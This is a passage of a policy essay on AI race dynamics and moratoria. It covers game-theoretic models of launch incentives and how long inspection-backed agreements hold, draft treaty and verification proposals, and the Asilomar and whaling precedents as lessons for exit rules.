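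A player who thinks its own system is safer has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example, if the player puts the rival's chance of a safe launch at 40% instead of 50%, the premium is 10% of D, or 1. That alone offsets the player's loss from launching, so it would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. A larger D makes the player more eager to launch. Tan therefore expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

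Among other changes, Tan proposes a deposit that a company forfeits if it launches without independent safety certification. Tan sets it at 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, so that the company counts the other player's loss as well as its own, though D would be enough to close the suicide region. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post 2D, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

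The other change is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of it, and the share approaches half as ruin gets worse. But someone has to make the winner share. A country that has just gained a decisive advantage over every other might not keep its promise, and a rival that expects the promise to be broken will race anyway.

### How long an agreement can hold

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Inspections can change the payoffs by making it likely that a cheat gets caught in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long inspections can keep doing this between a leading country and a follower six months behind.

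If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both stop building more capable systems and continue safety research, neither falls behind. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% with a 12-month joint pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

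Computing power doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so a country that cheats later in the pause can advance faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

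Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for racing and 3.2 for cheating undetected. A country caught cheating ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for cooperating. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to detect a cheat after 18 months on average. Inspectors then need 6.9 months for a 32% chance of detection, and the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

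| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries gain by cooperating |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

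The decline is more credible than the dates, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. Other choices also affect the results. If governments believed the scenario's own 80% risk, the leader would at first rather let a cheat get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the scenario a leader that restarts on schedule still finishes first. A country that cheats anyway has only a 32% chance of being detected.

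An 18.9-month agreement is long enough for the 16-month pause that is best in Bostrom's multiphase model at a 50% starting risk, but too short for the 6.3-year pause that is best at 80%, or for the nine-year base-case wait. Because growing computing power drives the decline, a treaty that also froze the number and speed of chips would stop the decline in this model.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. The leading developer can use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but leads are now only a few months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing unilaterally. Gan's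 figure of 12 months is right only if the follower depends heavily on copying.

A national moratorium can last longer, but work may move abroad or underground. If the moratorium exempts national security, Bostrom expects AI work to shift to the military, where it would be less open and there would be a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Companies might also put their effort into paperwork that doesn't reduce the real dangers.

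Even a well-run national rule can increase the global danger if a rival keeps racing. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling on monthly risk cuts the danger from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, but raises the global danger from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power throughout and giving safety 25% lowers the global danger to 41%. Governments that restrain their own companies should therefore spread the delay out or start it early.

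An international ban would bind the rival too, but Bostrom says it could lead to secret programmes, conflict over accusations of cheating, and an enforcement system that turns totalitarian. If enforcement were loose, only the least cooperative states would continue. He thinks a smaller agreement might avoid some of these problems. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

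### What pause advocates say about cheating

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty relies on advanced AI needing thousands of expensive chips from very few manufacturers. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 top chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

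Chips are easier to control than algorithms. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by about two thirds. At that pace, in a little over four years, a system that now takes 10^24 calculations would take fewer than 10^22, and nobody would be monitoring it. Scher and colleagues reluctantly conclude that the treaty has to restrict research as well.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and inspectors who work inside AI companies. About half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight top chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to detect every group of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, which are easier to detect. Scher's informal guess is that a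 legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10% of its present level. If that guess is right and progress slowed in proportion, the four years would become at least 40. Some of the tools for checking restrictions don't exist yet, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to start building them early because some will take years regardless of funding.

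Scher and colleagues answer the concern about totalitarianism by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply is fair if the system of control is temporary but weaker if it is permanent, so its strength depends on the pause ending.

Diplomacy is far behind these plans. In September 2026 the United States and China reportedly agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to have a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in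 charge of military AI*). Talks like these may calm fears about what a rival is doing, but they do not limit development.

### How a pause can go on for ever

Bostrom compares endless postponement to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water, and a minute later balks again. Each delay seems to do little harm. In the base case, launching one year after the best date reduces the 910 expected years by only about 1.4, but twenty such delays in a row reduce them by about 230.

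A pause can also continue because of who makes the decision, even if nobody procrastinates. Bostrom's example is a group of decision-makers who are never very old or very sick. When the launch date arrives, younger people have replaced those who chose it, and they have their own reasons to wait. At the age-specific death rates used earlier, people who are 50 today would choose to wait 13 years. But if the decision always rests with people who are 50 at the time, and they ask only whether a slightly longer wait would be better for them, they will wait 24 years, until the risk is below 4%. People aged 20 already die at the low rate that everyone would have after a success, so a council whose members were always 20 would never launch for the sake of longer life.

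Officials have a further reason to delay. They will be blamed if they approve a launch that goes wrong, but few people will blame them for deaths from old age during another year of review. Bostrom points out that competition normally limits such delay. A strict worldwide ban removes that competition, so the better an agreement restrains rivals, the more it needs a way to end.

Scher and colleagues say their halt should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Their suggested conditions include an alignment field with years of proven success, agreement among experts that its methods work, and a single, globally monitored project. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify a level of risk, a date or who decides. A few stubborn experts could block agreement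 indefinitely, and leaders could keep adding social problems to solve first.

### One moratorium that ended and one that lasted

In a July 1974 letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. They also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the US National Institutes of Health to write safety guidelines.

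At a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, participants replaced the general pause with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. Low-risk experiments could resume with ordinary care, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous stayed off limits. Official guidelines followed in June 1976, and the institutes relaxed them over the next few years as evidence of safety built up.

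The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists produced a method for setting safe limits, which the commission accepted in 1994 but never used. Lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority, and many members had come to oppose whaling at any level. The ban still stood in 2019, when Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling.

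Many people are glad that the whaling ban lasted, and it did not deny dying patients a treatment. But it shows that a review date does not by itself provide a way to end a pause. The commission had to hold a review, but it did not have to allow any whaling if the review found that some would be safe. The biologists, by contrast, had already planned a meeting, had a way to resume in stages and strongly wanted to get back to work. Their problem was also easier, because a leak from one laboratory would probably not have killed everyone, and they could learn from small experiments.

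### What an exit rule should contain

The rule should state the level of risk at which the pause ends and who estimates that risk. People will disagree about the level, since the base-case threshold is 19% for those who count only people now alive and 1% for those who care only about humanity's survival. They can still negotiate it before the pause begins, when nobody knows yet which estimate will be inconvenient. Those who estimate the risk should have nothing to gain from either a launch or a longer pause, and some of the people who decide should be old or seriously ill.

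Each renewal should depend on evidence that waiting is still making the launch safer. For people now alive, and with no rival, waiting is justified if the risk falls each year by at least 2.3% of its current level when the risk is 50%, 5.4% when it is 30%, and 9.2% when it is 20%. A slower fall should not trigger a launch automatically, because progress may have stalled while the danger is still terrible. The decision-makers should then change the research, launch, or say openly that they are giving up the remedy, rather than renew the pause out of habit.

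The rule also has to cover a rival that breaks the pause. It should state what counts as proof of a breach, how quickly the others may restart and which safety work they must finish first. Under Gan's assumptions, the time to respond gets shorter every month, so inspections should become more frequent as the pause goes on.

Finally, the rule needs a default for when the decision-makers can't agree. A minority can make the pause permanent if it continues by default, as happened with whaling, or force a launch at a 50% risk if it lapses by default. A better default is the one the biologists used, in which the safest work resumes first and each further step needs its own evidence.
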